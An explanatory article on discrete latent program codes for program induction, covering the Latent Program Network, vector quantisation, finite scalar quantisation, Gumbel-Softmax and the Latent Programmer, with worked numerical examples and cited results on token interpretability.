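# Discrete latent program codes: interpretability and expressive capacity

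## Latent programs and what it means to inspect one

Program inference is the task of finding a rule that produces the desired outputs for a few example inputs and also gives the right answer on new ones. For example, FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, completes a column once the user has typed the first few cells. Traditionally, the rule is a written program. Some neural networks instead hold it as a *latent program*, an internal representation that never has to appear as code. A latent program can be a vector of real numbers (a continuous code) or a short sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary that the network has learned (a discrete code). Researchers hope that people can read a token sequence because it looks much more like a program than a vector does, but whether they can depends partly on what counts as reading.

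*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as follows. An unknown program $p$ has produced a set of input-output pairs $S = \{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)\}$, called the specification. A model receives $S$ and a new input $x_{n+1}$, and has to return $p(x_{n+1})$. In one of the paper's examples, $p$ shifts a list two places to the left and moves the first two digits to the end, so 4 6 7 1 9 0 3 8 5 2 becomes 7 1 9 0 3 8 5 2 4 6. The task uses a new input because many rules can fit a single pair. A program that always outputs 7 1 9 0 3 8 5 2 4 6 also fits this one, but it is wrong for every other list.

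### Writing a program and carrying one out

A neural network can do this in two ways, which Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) compared directly in *RobustFill*. In program synthesis, the network writes a program as text, usually in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language designed for one kind of task. Their DSL edits text strings. To turn "January" into "jan", the program is `ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1,3))`, which takes characters one to three and puts them in lower case. In program induction, the network produces the output directly, and the program exists only in latent form. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) describes competing definitions of these terms as a problem, but draws much the same distinction. In its definition, synthesis returns a program, while induction learns to mimic one.

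For the list task, synthesis would end in a line such as `left_shift(x, 2)`. Macfarlane and colleagues give a longer example in the DSL of DeepCoder, a benchmark of list-processing programs. The program sorts the list 3 1 4 1 5, adds one to every number, keeps the numbers above three, and sums what remains, which gives 15. Each of these steps is a primitive, a basic operation used to build longer programs. A reader can stop after any line and check whether the intermediate list is correct.

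Written programs also allow an automatic check. Devlin and colleagues could run each candidate on the given examples and discard any that produced a wrong output, although a program that passes may still fail on new inputs. They could not check the latent program of their induction model this way. Their synthesis model reached 92% on 205 real spreadsheet tasks, ahead of the comparable induction model.

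Program synthesis requires a domain-specific language (DSL), which someone has to design and which may not carry over to another domain. It also requires training examples paired with their programs. Latent programs require neither, but they do need an *executor*, the network that applies a latent program to an input and produces an output. Papers also call the executor an interpreter or a decoder. A *program decoder* instead writes the latent program out as text in a programming language.

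### The Latent Program Network

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) introduces the Latent Program Network (LPN), which is built around a continuous code. The LPN consists of an encoder and an executor, with a search between them. Both are small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Suppose the specification for the shift task contains three pairs of lists. The encoder processes each pair separately and returns a Gaussian distribution over vectors, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. A distribution suits the problem better than a single point because many programs fit any one pair, as the constant rule above shows. The LPN then draws one vector from each Gaussian and averages the three. Averaging makes the order of the pairs irrelevant and lets the same network work with one example or nineteen.

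This average is a first guess, and for an unfamiliar program often a poor one. The next stage is test-time search, which adjusts the latent program while all the network's weights stay fixed. Its target is the vector under which the executor assigns the known outputs the highest probability:

$$z' \in \arg\max_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that the executor, with weights $\theta$, gives to output $y_i$ when it receives input $x_i$ and latent program $z$. Call the whole sum $J(z)$. The executor is a neural network, so one can differentiate $J$ with respect to $z$ and climb it in small steps:

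$$z'_k = z'_{k-1} + \alpha \, \nabla J(z'_{k-1})$$

The starting point $z'_0$ is the average, and $\alpha$ is the step size. After the last step, the system keeps the best vector it has found, which may not be the last one, and the executor applies it to the new list. The same sum also restores a graded version of the check that Devlin and colleagues lacked. If the known outputs remain improbable, the latent program does not explain the examples.

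A toy problem shows roughly how much the search contributes. In the Pattern task, every input is a black 10 × 10 grid with one blue pixel, and the program pastes a particular 4 × 4 pattern at that pixel. An LPN with about a million parameters got 3.2% of the test cases right from the average alone and 67.5% after 100 gradient steps. When Macfarlane and Bonnet also included one gradient step in training, the figures were 8.6% and 99.5%. Taking the best of 250 random draws from the second model's encoder distribution gave only 10.2%, so the direction of the gradient matters far more than the number of vectors tried.

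Search also helped with out-of-distribution patterns, which are of a kind held out of training. An LPN trained on patterns with half their cells coloured scored 0% on fully coloured ones without search and 88% with it. However, every program in this task pastes a pattern. Only the pattern was new, which is a different challenge from a new sequence of operations.

On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of small grid puzzles that each follow their own rule, a 178-million-parameter LPN trained from scratch solved 15.5% of the evaluation puzzles with search and half as many without it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, lists a newer system with a score of 94.5%, but the LPN is still of interest because it is small enough to inspect in detail.

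### Leaving out the pair to be predicted

An encoder that receives both the input and the output of an example can pass on the output instead of encoding the program that produced it. If training rewarded the network for reproducing the output of a pair that the encoder had just processed, the encoder could copy 7 1 9 0 3 8 5 2 4 6 into the vector and the executor could print it. The training error would fall without either network learning anything about shifting.

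Macfarlane and Bonnet therefore leave the target pair out. To predict $y_i$ they average the vectors of the other pairs only,

$$\bar{z}_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} z_j ,$$

and run any search steps on those other pairs too. From the resulting vector $z'_i$ they compute the loss on the pair they left out:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, z'_i) + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x_i, y_i) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

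The log-probability term is small only if a vector inferred from other lists gives the right answer on this one. The pairs share a rule, but the other lists contain different digits in a different order, so a stored answer does not help. The remaining term measures how far the encoder's Gaussian $q_\phi$ is from a standard normal distribution. With a small weight $\beta$, it keeps the codes for all programs in one compact region.

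This danger arises in practice. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, trained a continuous code on pairs that showed an object before and after a move across a grid. The encoder had to infer each program from a single pair, so it received the same output that the executor had to produce. The code scored 0.975 on the example it came from, but 0.001 on transfer, where the inferred program is applied to a different input.

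Even with a pair left out of training, the search can still overfit the vector to the given examples at test time. On a number-sequence task, an LPN trained with one gradient step scored 0.86 after ten search steps and 0.82 after a hundred. Macfarlane and Bonnet regard this as robust, and it is compared with test-time training, which adjusts the whole network's weights to the examples and fell from 0.73 to 0.12 over the same range.

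### What there is to see in a vector

The LPN represents a rule such as "shift left by two" as a list of 32 numbers in the small Pattern models and 256 in the ARC-AGI model. These numbers have no labels, but a person can examine where the code lies in the latent space, which codes lie near it, and what the executor does when given it.

A latent space with only two coordinates can be plotted in full. Macfarlane and Bonnet did this for a small version of the Pattern task, with 4 × 4 grids and 2 × 2 patterns. They ran the executor at points spread over the plane and arranged the resulting patterns in a square. Neighbouring points gave similar patterns, and the colours changed gradually from one region to the next. An online demo, *Interactive Visualization of a Latent Program Network (LPN)*, lets visitors click on any point to see its output, over a heatmap of how well each point explains two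 given examples. The paper's plots of the same quantity show why the search can fail. Only a small part of the plane explains the examples, and from some starting points the search ends at a local maximum that gives the wrong pattern.

Codes with 256 coordinates can't be plotted directly, so people use projections. For the ARC-AGI model, Macfarlane and Bonnet used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay near. Codes from different examples of the same program formed clusters, which they take as strong evidence that the codes carry information about programs. However, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same plot as data with well-separated ones. Their construction preserves the rank order of the distances, so the LPN plot is still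 evidence of which codes lie closest to which, but not of how far apart the programs are.

It is also unremarkable for neighbouring codes to behave alike. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) examines two earlier systems that learn latent spaces for DSL programs, using training meant to place programs with similar behaviour near each other. The space of written programs, which requires no training, did about as well on the measure those systems optimise.

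A map of this kind doesn't show a program's steps. Anyone who finds `left_shift(x, 1)` twice in a row in a written program can see that a shift by two is made of two shifts by one. In an LPN, the two rules are two points, and nothing in the design makes one a component of the other. Macfarlane and colleagues call this a monolithic embedding, meaning that one vector represents the whole program and the executor carries it out in a fixed number of computation steps. The limitation also affects accuracy. They trained an LPN on shifts of one to five places, where it was perfect, but it scored 0% on shifts of six to ten, and 3% with search.

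Their own model, the Neural Language Interpreter, uses a discrete code for the same task. It stores a shift by one as the token 231 and a shift by two as 231 231.

### Three tests of interpretability

In that code, 231 is only an index into a vocabulary of 512 entries. Nobody assigned it the meaning "shift left by one", though that is the obvious reading. Baek and colleagues make this point about the tokens in their own system, which start out as abstract symbols and acquire meaning through what the executor does when it receives them. They add that these meanings are not guaranteed to match concepts people would recognise. A claim about what a token means is therefore a claim about the executor's behaviour, and it can be tested more or less strictly.

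The weakest test is *association*, or whether the token co-occurs with the operation. One collects codes for many specifications whose true programs are known, and counts how often token 231 appears when the program contains a shift and when it does not.

*Isolated effect* is whether executing the token alone performs the operation. To test this, one runs the executor with only the code 231 on a wide variety of lists and compares the outputs with the same lists shifted by one place.

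*Recombination* tests whether token 231 still contributes one shift each time when it is placed before and after other tokens, in sequences that never occurred in training. The Neural Language Interpreter's code for a shift of eight places, which was not among its training tasks, contains 231 four times and another token, 476, twice. The shifts add up to eight if each 231 stands for one place and each 476 for two.

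The association between a token and an operation is easy to measure and easy to over-interpret. Suppose every training program that sorts a list then reverses it. A token that accompanies sorting will accompany reversing just as reliably, so co-occurrence counts cannot show which of the two the token causes, or whether a neighbouring token is responsible instead.

The executor may also ignore the token altogether. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, where they trained pairs of artificial agents to play simple matrix games and send each other messages. An agent's messages carried information about its next move but had no influence on the other agent. A researcher reading the logs would still have concluded that the two were communicating. Lowe and colleagues call the correlation between message and move "positive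 signaling" and the influence on the recipient "positive listening". They measure influence by changing the message and checking whether the recipient acts differently. Executing a token by itself applies the same idea to a program code.

Researchers studying language models have run into this problem with probes, small classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests this can happen when activations contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

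A token that works alone can also fail when combined with others, because the executor may respond to it differently in that context. The clearest measurements of such a gap concern vectors, which are a continuous code. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a language model worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and extracted from its activations a single vector that represents the task. They then added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without any examples. Across six tasks, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. This result measures only the effect of a vector used alone.

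Recombining vectors worked less reliably. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result, which should mean "capital of the last country", produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model had ten worked examples. The same arithmetic for "translate the last word into French" produced the right answer only 6% of the time. The English–French vector alone had worked in about 45% of cases, counting only words that the model could translate when it had examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a single vector could trigger a mapping or its inverse, but accuracy dropped to about chance on tasks that mixed the two directions.

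A continuous code can have parts that recombine to some extent. But the LPN's vector is not designed to have separate parts that can be moved and tried elsewhere, as the token at each position in a sequence can.

Good performance on new programs cannot replace the recombination test. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) studied codes that neural networks developed to describe inputs with several attributes to each other. It tested whether networks with more compositional codes, by standard measures, were better at handling new combinations of attributes. Compositionality and generalization were significantly correlated on at least one measure in only 4 of 141 experimental settings. Some networks handled new combinations almost perfectly with codes that were not compositional, so a high score on unseen programs does not establish what any single token does.

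## Turning a continuous vector into tokens

All three tests require tokens, but the layers of a neural network produce real numbers, so the model has to replace a vector with an entry from a finite vocabulary. This step makes training difficult because gradient descent depends on how the loss changes when a number changes slightly. A slight change in the vector usually leaves the chosen token, and therefore the loss, the same, but occasionally it switches the token and the loss jumps. Neither case provides a useful gradient for training the encoder.

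Choosing a single token is not differentiable, and there are two standard ways around this. Vector quantisation picks one token and uses an approximate gradient. Gumbel-Softmax uses a weighted mixture of tokens, for which the gradient is exact. *Latent Programmer* (Hong, Dohan et al., 2021) uses vector quantisation for codes that a program decoder turns into text, while the Neural Language Interpreter uses Gumbel-Softmax.

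### Vector quantisation

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, used vector quantisation to compress images and speech into tokens. The codebook holds one learned vector $e_j$ for each token. The encoder produces a vector $z$, and the model looks up the nearest entry:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert$$

The next network then receives $e_k$ in place of $z$.

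Suppose the encoder outputs $z = (0.8, 0.3)$ and the codebook has three tokens, with vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The squared distances from $z$ are 0.13, 1.13 and 4.93, so the model picks token 1 and the executor receives $(1, 0)$. The executor does not receive the difference between $z$ and this vector, $(-0.2, 0.3)$.

The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(e_k) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2$$

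The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its contents as a constant, so each squared distance moves only one of the two vectors. The middle term, the codebook loss, pulls the token's vector towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the token's vector. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25, so in the example the codebook loss is 0.13 and the commitment loss is 0.0325. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook loss moves token 1 from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.96, 0.06)$ and leaves tokens 2 and 3 unchanged.

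The task loss has to train the encoder, but its gradient cannot pass through the lookup. The straight-through estimator treats the lookup as the identity and copies the gradient from $e_k$ to $z$. If the executor's gradient at $(1, 0)$ is $(0.5, -1)$, the encoder also receives $(0.5, -1)$. Repeated updates like this lower the first coordinate of $z$ and raise the second. Once the second is clearly larger, token 2 becomes the nearest entry and the code changes.

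### How vector quantisation fails

The copied gradient is computed at $(1, 0)$, but the encoder's output is at $(0.8, 0.3)$. Suppose the loss is $(u - 0.9)^2$, where $u$ is the first coordinate. Its slope is +0.2 at $u = 1$ and −0.2 at $u = 0.8$, so the copied gradient pushes the encoder to lower $u$ when it should raise it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, call the size of this mismatch the gradient gap. For a smooth executor, the gap is at most proportional to the distance between $z$ and the token's vector. They also warn against using the gap to compare models, because it spikes when a codebook fails but can then drop to zero as the encoder easily learns to match the few tokens still in use.

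That failure is codebook collapse, in which most tokens are never chosen. It follows from the update in the example, where only token 1 moved. The encoder's outputs drift throughout training, and a token that is not the nearest entry for any of them gets no update and ends up further from them. *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which drift leaves tokens unused, the remaining tokens fit the encoder's outputs less well, the straight-through gradient becomes less accurate, and the drift gets worse.

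Collapse can be detected by counting the tokens in use. Huh and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,024 tokens from a random start, and only 6.8% of the tokens were active. When they replaced every token unused for 20 training steps with a randomly chosen encoder output, 99.9% were active and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.6%. They think this replacement doesn't fix the underlying cause, because the encoder still drifts.

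If the codebook vectors are much longer than the encoder's outputs, nearly every output is closest to the shortest codebook vector. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues, 2020) tested several fixes on speech recognition. Plain vector quantisation had a perplexity (the effective number of tokens in use) of 16 and a phoneme error rate of 16.9%. Normalising the encoder's outputs, raising the codebook's learning rate and periodically rebuilding the codebook from recent outputs together increased perplexity to 574 and cut the error rate to 9.8%, below the 11.6% of a model without quantisation. More tokens did not always mean fewer errors. One variant had an error rate of 10.5% with a perplexity of 62, and another had 13.1% with 151.

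Token counts need even more careful interpretation for program codes. The Neural Language Interpreter's training loss includes a small penalty for using many different tokens, and its published codes for list shifts use two of the 512 available. This is economical if the two tokens can express every shift, but it would be a collapse if different programs received the same code and the executor could not tell them apart.

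The decoder can also ignore the code even when the count is healthy. Van den Oord and colleagues present vector quantisation as a way to avoid this problem, which is common in models with powerful decoders. Vector quantisation alone was not enough in the Latent Programmer, whose program decoder receives the specification alongside the code and can try to write the program from the specification alone. Hong and colleagues prevented this with a warm-up of 10,000 training steps, in which they replaced the code with averaged embeddings of the ground-truth program so that the decoder received useful information from the start. One can detect an ignored code by swapping codes between specifications, much as Lowe and colleagues changed the messages between their agents.

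### More stable quantisers

Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) does away with the learned codebook. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, have the encoder output only a few numbers, squeeze each one into a fixed range and round it to an integer. With five levels per number, the vector $(0.8, 0.3)$ becomes

$$\big(2\tanh 0.8,\; 2\tanh 0.3\big) = (1.33,\; 0.58) \;\to\; (1, 1).$$

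Each of the two integers ranges from −2 to 2, so there are 25 combinations, and each combination is a token. The grid is fixed, so there are no token vectors to update as the encoder changes, and the method needs neither a codebook loss nor a commitment loss.

In Mentzer and colleagues' image experiments, FSQ used almost all of its roughly 16,000 tokens, while vector quantisation used less than half of its tokens once the codebook had more than 2,048. In a depth-estimation model, vector quantisation used 99% of its tokens with a training routine that splits popular tokens to replace unused ones, and 0.78% without it. FSQ needed no such routine, and its results were within 0.5–3% of vector quantisation's.

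The original squeezing function, $\tanh(x)$, does not spread typical encoder outputs evenly over the levels, so some levels get little use. *iFSQ* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces $\tanh(x)$, which equals $2\sigma(2x) - 1$, with $2\sigma(1.6x) - 1$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the encoder outputs follow a normal distribution, the squeezed values are then nearly uniform. In an illustration with nine equally spaced levels, effective use was 83.3% on normal data and 100% on uniform data.

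Other methods keep the learned codebook and make it follow the encoder. SimVQ passes all the token vectors through one shared matrix, so an update to any token also moves the others. NSVQ, Lu and colleagues' method, also moves tokens that were close to being chosen, and freezes the encoder once training has settled. Lu and colleagues compared these approaches on images, using a codebook of about 65,000 tokens. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the reconstructed images and the originals, so lower is better.

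| Quantiser | Tokens used | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Standard vector quantisation (VQGAN) | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| FSQ | 100% | 2.80 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 2.39 |
| NSVQ | 100% | 2.10 |

The last three all use every token and still differ in quality, so full usage is not sufficient for a good code.

Improving the gradient alone does not prevent collapse either. *DiVeQ* (2025) describes the rotation trick, which passes the gradient through the rotation and rescaling that map $z$ to its token, instead of copying the gradient unchanged. In *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices*, Morita (2025) tested this trick on three image set-ups, and the models used 3.1%, 78.8% and 0.2% of their tokens.

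FSQ therefore fixes the unused tokens and the drift away from the codebook. It still relies on the straight-through gradient and does not stop a decoder from ignoring the code. It can also become fragile when several quantisers are chained, according to *Robust Residual Finite Scalar Quantization for Neural Compression* (2025), because each later stage has to encode the errors of the one before. Stability does not make tokens meaningful either. Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that individual tokens stood for fixed visual concepts, with FSQ or with vector quantisation.

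These comparisons use images, and program codes may behave differently. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a somewhat closer case. It uses FSQ to learn a vocabulary of skills for an agent, and one stated reason is that FSQ avoids codebook collapse.

### Gumbel-Softmax

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) avoids the jump between tokens by mixing them. The model first gives each token a score, called a logit. This can be the dot product of $z$ and the token's codebook vector, which for $z = (0.8, 0.3)$ and the three tokens above gives logits of 0.8, 0.3 and −1.1. The Neural Language Interpreter computes the logits with a small network instead.

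The model then adds random noise $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, called Gumbel noise, to each logit, where $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Always picking the token with the highest total would select each token with exactly its softmax probability, which here is about 57% for token 1 and 35% for token 2.

Picking the highest total would bring back the jump, so Gumbel-Softmax turns the totals into weights that add up to one:

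$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big((l_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((l_m + g_m)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $l_j$ is the logit of token $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the noise comes out as 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4. The totals are then 1.0, 1.4 and −1.5, so token 2 wins this draw even though token 1 had the higher logit. The temperature determines by how much:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
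|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The executor receives a mixture of the codebook vectors in these proportions. At a temperature of 0.5, the mixture is about $(0.31, 0.69)$, which is not any token's vector.

Every weight changes smoothly with the logits, so ordinary gradients reach the encoder. These gradients are exact for the mixture, but *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which independently introduced the same method, notes that they are biased for the discrete choice it approximates. A lower temperature brings the mixture closer to a single token but makes the gradients vary more between draws. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, which is known as annealing. In one experiment they stopped at 0.5.

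Macfarlane and colleagues chose Gumbel-Softmax for the Neural Language Interpreter mainly because it trains more stably than vector quantisation. Removing Gumbel-Softmax's random noise from the encoder cut accuracy on programs outside the training distribution from 97% to 76%. The executor applies the same method to its intermediate results, and removing the noise there cut accuracy to 5%.

### How fast to lower the temperature

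Macfarlane and colleagues compared annealing speeds on list shifts of one to five places. They lowered the encoder's temperature from 8.0 to 0.5 and the executor's from 2.0 to 0.5, then held both at 0.5 for the rest of the 100,000 training steps. They varied only the number of steps over which the temperatures fell. The accuracies below are for shifts of the kind seen in training, averaged over three runs.

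| Annealing steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

The model did not recover in the 99,000 steps that remained after the fastest descent. This may be because low temperatures cut off the alternatives too early. In the example above, token 3 has a weight of 0.26 at a temperature of 8.0 and less than one in a trillion at 0.1, so almost no gradient reaches its logit in that draw. The interpreter's temperature stops at 0.5, where the effect is milder but may still be strong enough to lock in poor choices made before the executor has learned what any token should do.

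The failure is easy to notice because it ruins accuracy even on familiar programs. Both temperatures fell together, so the test cannot show which one was responsible. An average of 0.41 over three runs could also mean one success and two failures. The sensitivity may be specific to this model. *The Concrete Distribution* reports that annealing was not important in its experiments, and Jang and colleagues kept the temperature fixed at 1 on one of their tasks.

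### The gap between soft and hard codes

A final temperature of 0.5 leaves the code soft, meaning that each position holds a mixture of tokens. A hard code has exactly one token at each position. Jang and colleagues train with soft codes and switch to hard ones for evaluation. The Neural Language Interpreter still uses soft codes at test time, when its search adjusts a soft code and the executor runs the result. Macfarlane and colleagues chose this to avoid a mismatch between the code the search optimised and the code the executor received. A printed sequence such as 231 231 is therefore a rounded version of the program that ran, and the model's accuracy was measured on the unrounded version.

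Rounding can hide a real difference. Consider two soft codes, each with two positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Printed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 98% 231, 2% 476 | 98% 231, 2% 476 | 231 231 |
| Code B | 98% 231, 2% 476 | 55% 231, 45% 476 | 231 231 |

The executor receives clearly different vectors at the second position. Suppose it has learned to shift by one place when it receives nearly pure 231, and by two when it receives an even blend. Code A then shifts the list by two places and code B by three, but a reader sees the same program for both. Because the weights are real numbers, they can in principle carry much of the information in a continuous code.

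When van den Oord and colleagues tried to train an image model from scratch with a soft code that gradually hardened, the decoder learned to recover the encoder's continuous output from the mixing weights, and "no actual quantisation took place".

Morita's experiments show that a model can use every token and still reconstruct images poorly from hard codes. Morita trained image models with soft codes and tested them with hard ones. A common training penalty encourages the model to use all tokens equally on average. A model trained with this penalty used 100% of its 1,024 tokens, but at least a quarter of its soft codes were spread over the equivalent of 910 tokens or more. Its reconstructions from hard tokens were very poor, with an FID of 260. This suggests that the information was in the soft codes' weights and was lost in rounding. Morita's alternative penalty pulls some soft codes towards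 each pure token. With it, at least three quarters of the codes had nearly all their weight on one token, and the FID was between 72 and 78.

For a program code, the gap is straightforward to measure. One runs the executor with the soft code $z$ and again with its rounded version $\hat{z}$, and subtracts the losses:

$$\Delta = \sum_i -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \hat{z}) \;-\; \sum_i -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

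If the soft code gives the right output for one pair a probability of 0.95 and the hard code gives it 0.40, the losses are 0.05 and 0.92, and the gap is 0.87. The gap is most informative on pairs that the search did not use. A gap near zero on those pairs would mean that the printed tokens account for the model's performance. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) defines the same quantity for networks that learn which logic gates to use, and notes that it can be negative because rounding sometimes helps.

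The Neural Language Interpreter needs the measurement twice, because the lists its executor passes between steps are also mixtures. Rounding only the program tokens tests whether the printed program is enough, while also rounding the intermediate lists tests whether each step produces a definite result that a person could check.

Training can also narrow the gap. In the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax, the executor receives one hard token during training, and only the gradient comes from the mixture. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses this method for logic gate networks, so that they train with the same hard choices they use after training. The straight-through version can be less accurate. On an image-modelling task where Jang and colleagues evaluated both versions with hard codes, its loss was 107.8, compared with 101.5 for the ordinary version. Macfarlane and colleagues leave the straight-through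 option off.

Even if the gap is large, the model may have a good hard program for the task. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* notes that, for gates, taking the option with the largest weight in each place may not give the best discrete network. For code B, it would also make sense to try 231 476, which shifts by three places if 476 stands for two.

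## Tokens that summarise written programs

The Latent Programmer (Hong et al., 2021) decodes a discrete code into DSL text and has no executor, because an ordinary interpreter runs that text. Its tokens summarise a program that people can already read, so it is fairly easy to check what each token stands for. Large language models have since replaced such systems for writing code, and its accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Its results on token meanings are still useful because the evidence on what tokens mean in the later models described below is mostly selected examples and plots.

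### From program text to a plan

Hong and colleagues started from the idea that programmers decide on the structure of a program before its details. One of their tasks gives four input-output pairs with the same pattern, such as "Jacob,Ethan,James 11" and "11:J.E.J.". A person might first plan "number, initial, initial, initial", then work out which functions extract these parts and where the punctuation goes. In the Latent Programmer, a discrete code takes the place of this plan. In their conference slides, they point out that the model can assign arbitrary meanings to the code's tokens.

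The model consists of three transformers. One of them, the program encoder, runs only during training. It processes the text of the true program, then halves the sequence length twice with convolutions, layers that merge neighbouring positions, so a program of 16 DSL tokens becomes four vectors. Vector quantisation then replaces each vector with the nearest of 40 codebook entries. Hong and colleagues set each entry to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, instead of training the entries with a codebook loss.

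The latent predictor receives only the specification. It predicts the tokens the encoder would have produced for the unknown program, generating them one at a time until it produces an end marker. The program decoder then generates the program from the predicted tokens and the specification.

Training adds three losses together. For a program $Y$ with specification $X$, let $e$ be the program encoder's output, $Z$ the tokens it is rounded to and $c_Z$ their codebook vectors:

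$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log p(Y \mid Z, X) + \beta \lVert e - \mathrm{sg}[c_Z] \rVert^2}_{\text{autoencoder}} \; \underbrace{- \log p(Z \mid X)}_{\text{latent prediction}} \; \underbrace{- \log p(Y \mid \tilde{Z}, X)}_{\text{end-to-end}}$$

The autoencoder loss trains the decoder to reproduce the program from the encoder's tokens, which pushes information about the program into the tokens. The term with $\beta$ is the usual commitment loss. The latent prediction loss trains the predictor to produce the encoder's tokens from the specification.

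The end-to-end loss prepares the decoder for the predictor's mistakes. With the other two losses alone, the decoder would train only on tokens made from the correct program, but at test time it has to use tokens the predictor outputs. For this loss, the decoder receives a soft code $\tilde{Z}$ weighted by the predictor's probabilities, so that gradients can reach the predictor.

At test time the decoder receives hard tokens, so a printed code shows exactly what the decoder receives, unlike the rounded codes of the Neural Language Interpreter. However, training requires the text of a program for every example.

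### Searching over plans

Hong and colleagues give a practical reason for using tokens: standard search methods work on them. Beam search builds a sequence one token at a time and keeps only the most probable partial sequences. The Latent Programmer uses it twice, first to find the $L$ most probable plans and then to find the $\lfloor B/L \rfloor$ most probable programs for each plan, where $B$ is the total budget of programs. Hong and colleagues set $L$ to about $\sqrt{B}$, so a budget of ten gives three plans with three programs each. The Latent Programmer then runs these programs on the examples and returns the first one that reproduces every output.

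Searching over plans produces more varied candidates than an ordinary beam search, whose candidates often differ only in small details. If the model wrongly plans to extract a first initial when the task needs the last one, fixing the mistake may take one token in the plan but changes in several places in the program.

The main test used a DSL like the one in RobustFill, with programs of up to ten expressions. Hong and colleagues counted a task as solved if any candidate program reproduced the given examples, which is a weaker requirement than producing correct outputs for new inputs. They compared the Latent Programmer with a RobustFill-style transformer that writes programs directly and two versions of their model that use continuous codes.

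| Model | 1 program | 10 programs | 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code (RobustFill transformer) | 47% | 51% | 61% |
| Continuous code, autoencoder | 47% | 50% | 60% |
| Continuous code, variational autoencoder | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Discrete code (Latent Programmer) | 51% | 57% | 68% |

The two models with continuous codes did no better than a model with no code, even though Hong and colleagues gave them the true program length. The plain autoencoder predicts a single code, so it has no alternative plans to try. The variational autoencoder predicts a distribution and can draw several codes from it, but these are random draws rather than a ranked list. Gradient search, as used in the Latent Program Network, would be hard to add because this decoder assigns probabilities to program text, not to the known outputs.

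Hong and colleagues credit the search, and their test of different numbers of plans supports this. With a budget of ten programs, one plan solved 52% of tasks, two plans 55%, three or five plans 57%, and ten plans 56%. One plan with one program solved 51%, so nine more programs for the same plan added only about one point. With roughly 1,000 test tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so that one-point gain could be noise.

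Search over several plans cannot explain the whole advantage, though. When limited to one program, and therefore one plan, the Latent Programmer still solved 51% of tasks, against 47% for the transformer without a code. Committing to a plan may help the decoder keep a long program consistent. The Latent Programmer also has more parameters, but it remained ahead when Hong and colleagues compared models of equal size.

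The gain came almost entirely from longer programs. With a budget of ten, both models solved about 94% of tasks whose true program had one expression, and they stayed within one percentage point of each other up to three expressions. From six expressions onwards, the gap grew with each additional expression. At ten expressions, the Latent Programmer solved 25.6% of tasks and the transformer 14.4%.

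The search does not need tokens that people can understand. A token that stood for "a number, or else the second initial" would work as well as one with a simpler meaning, as long as different tokens led the decoder to different programs.

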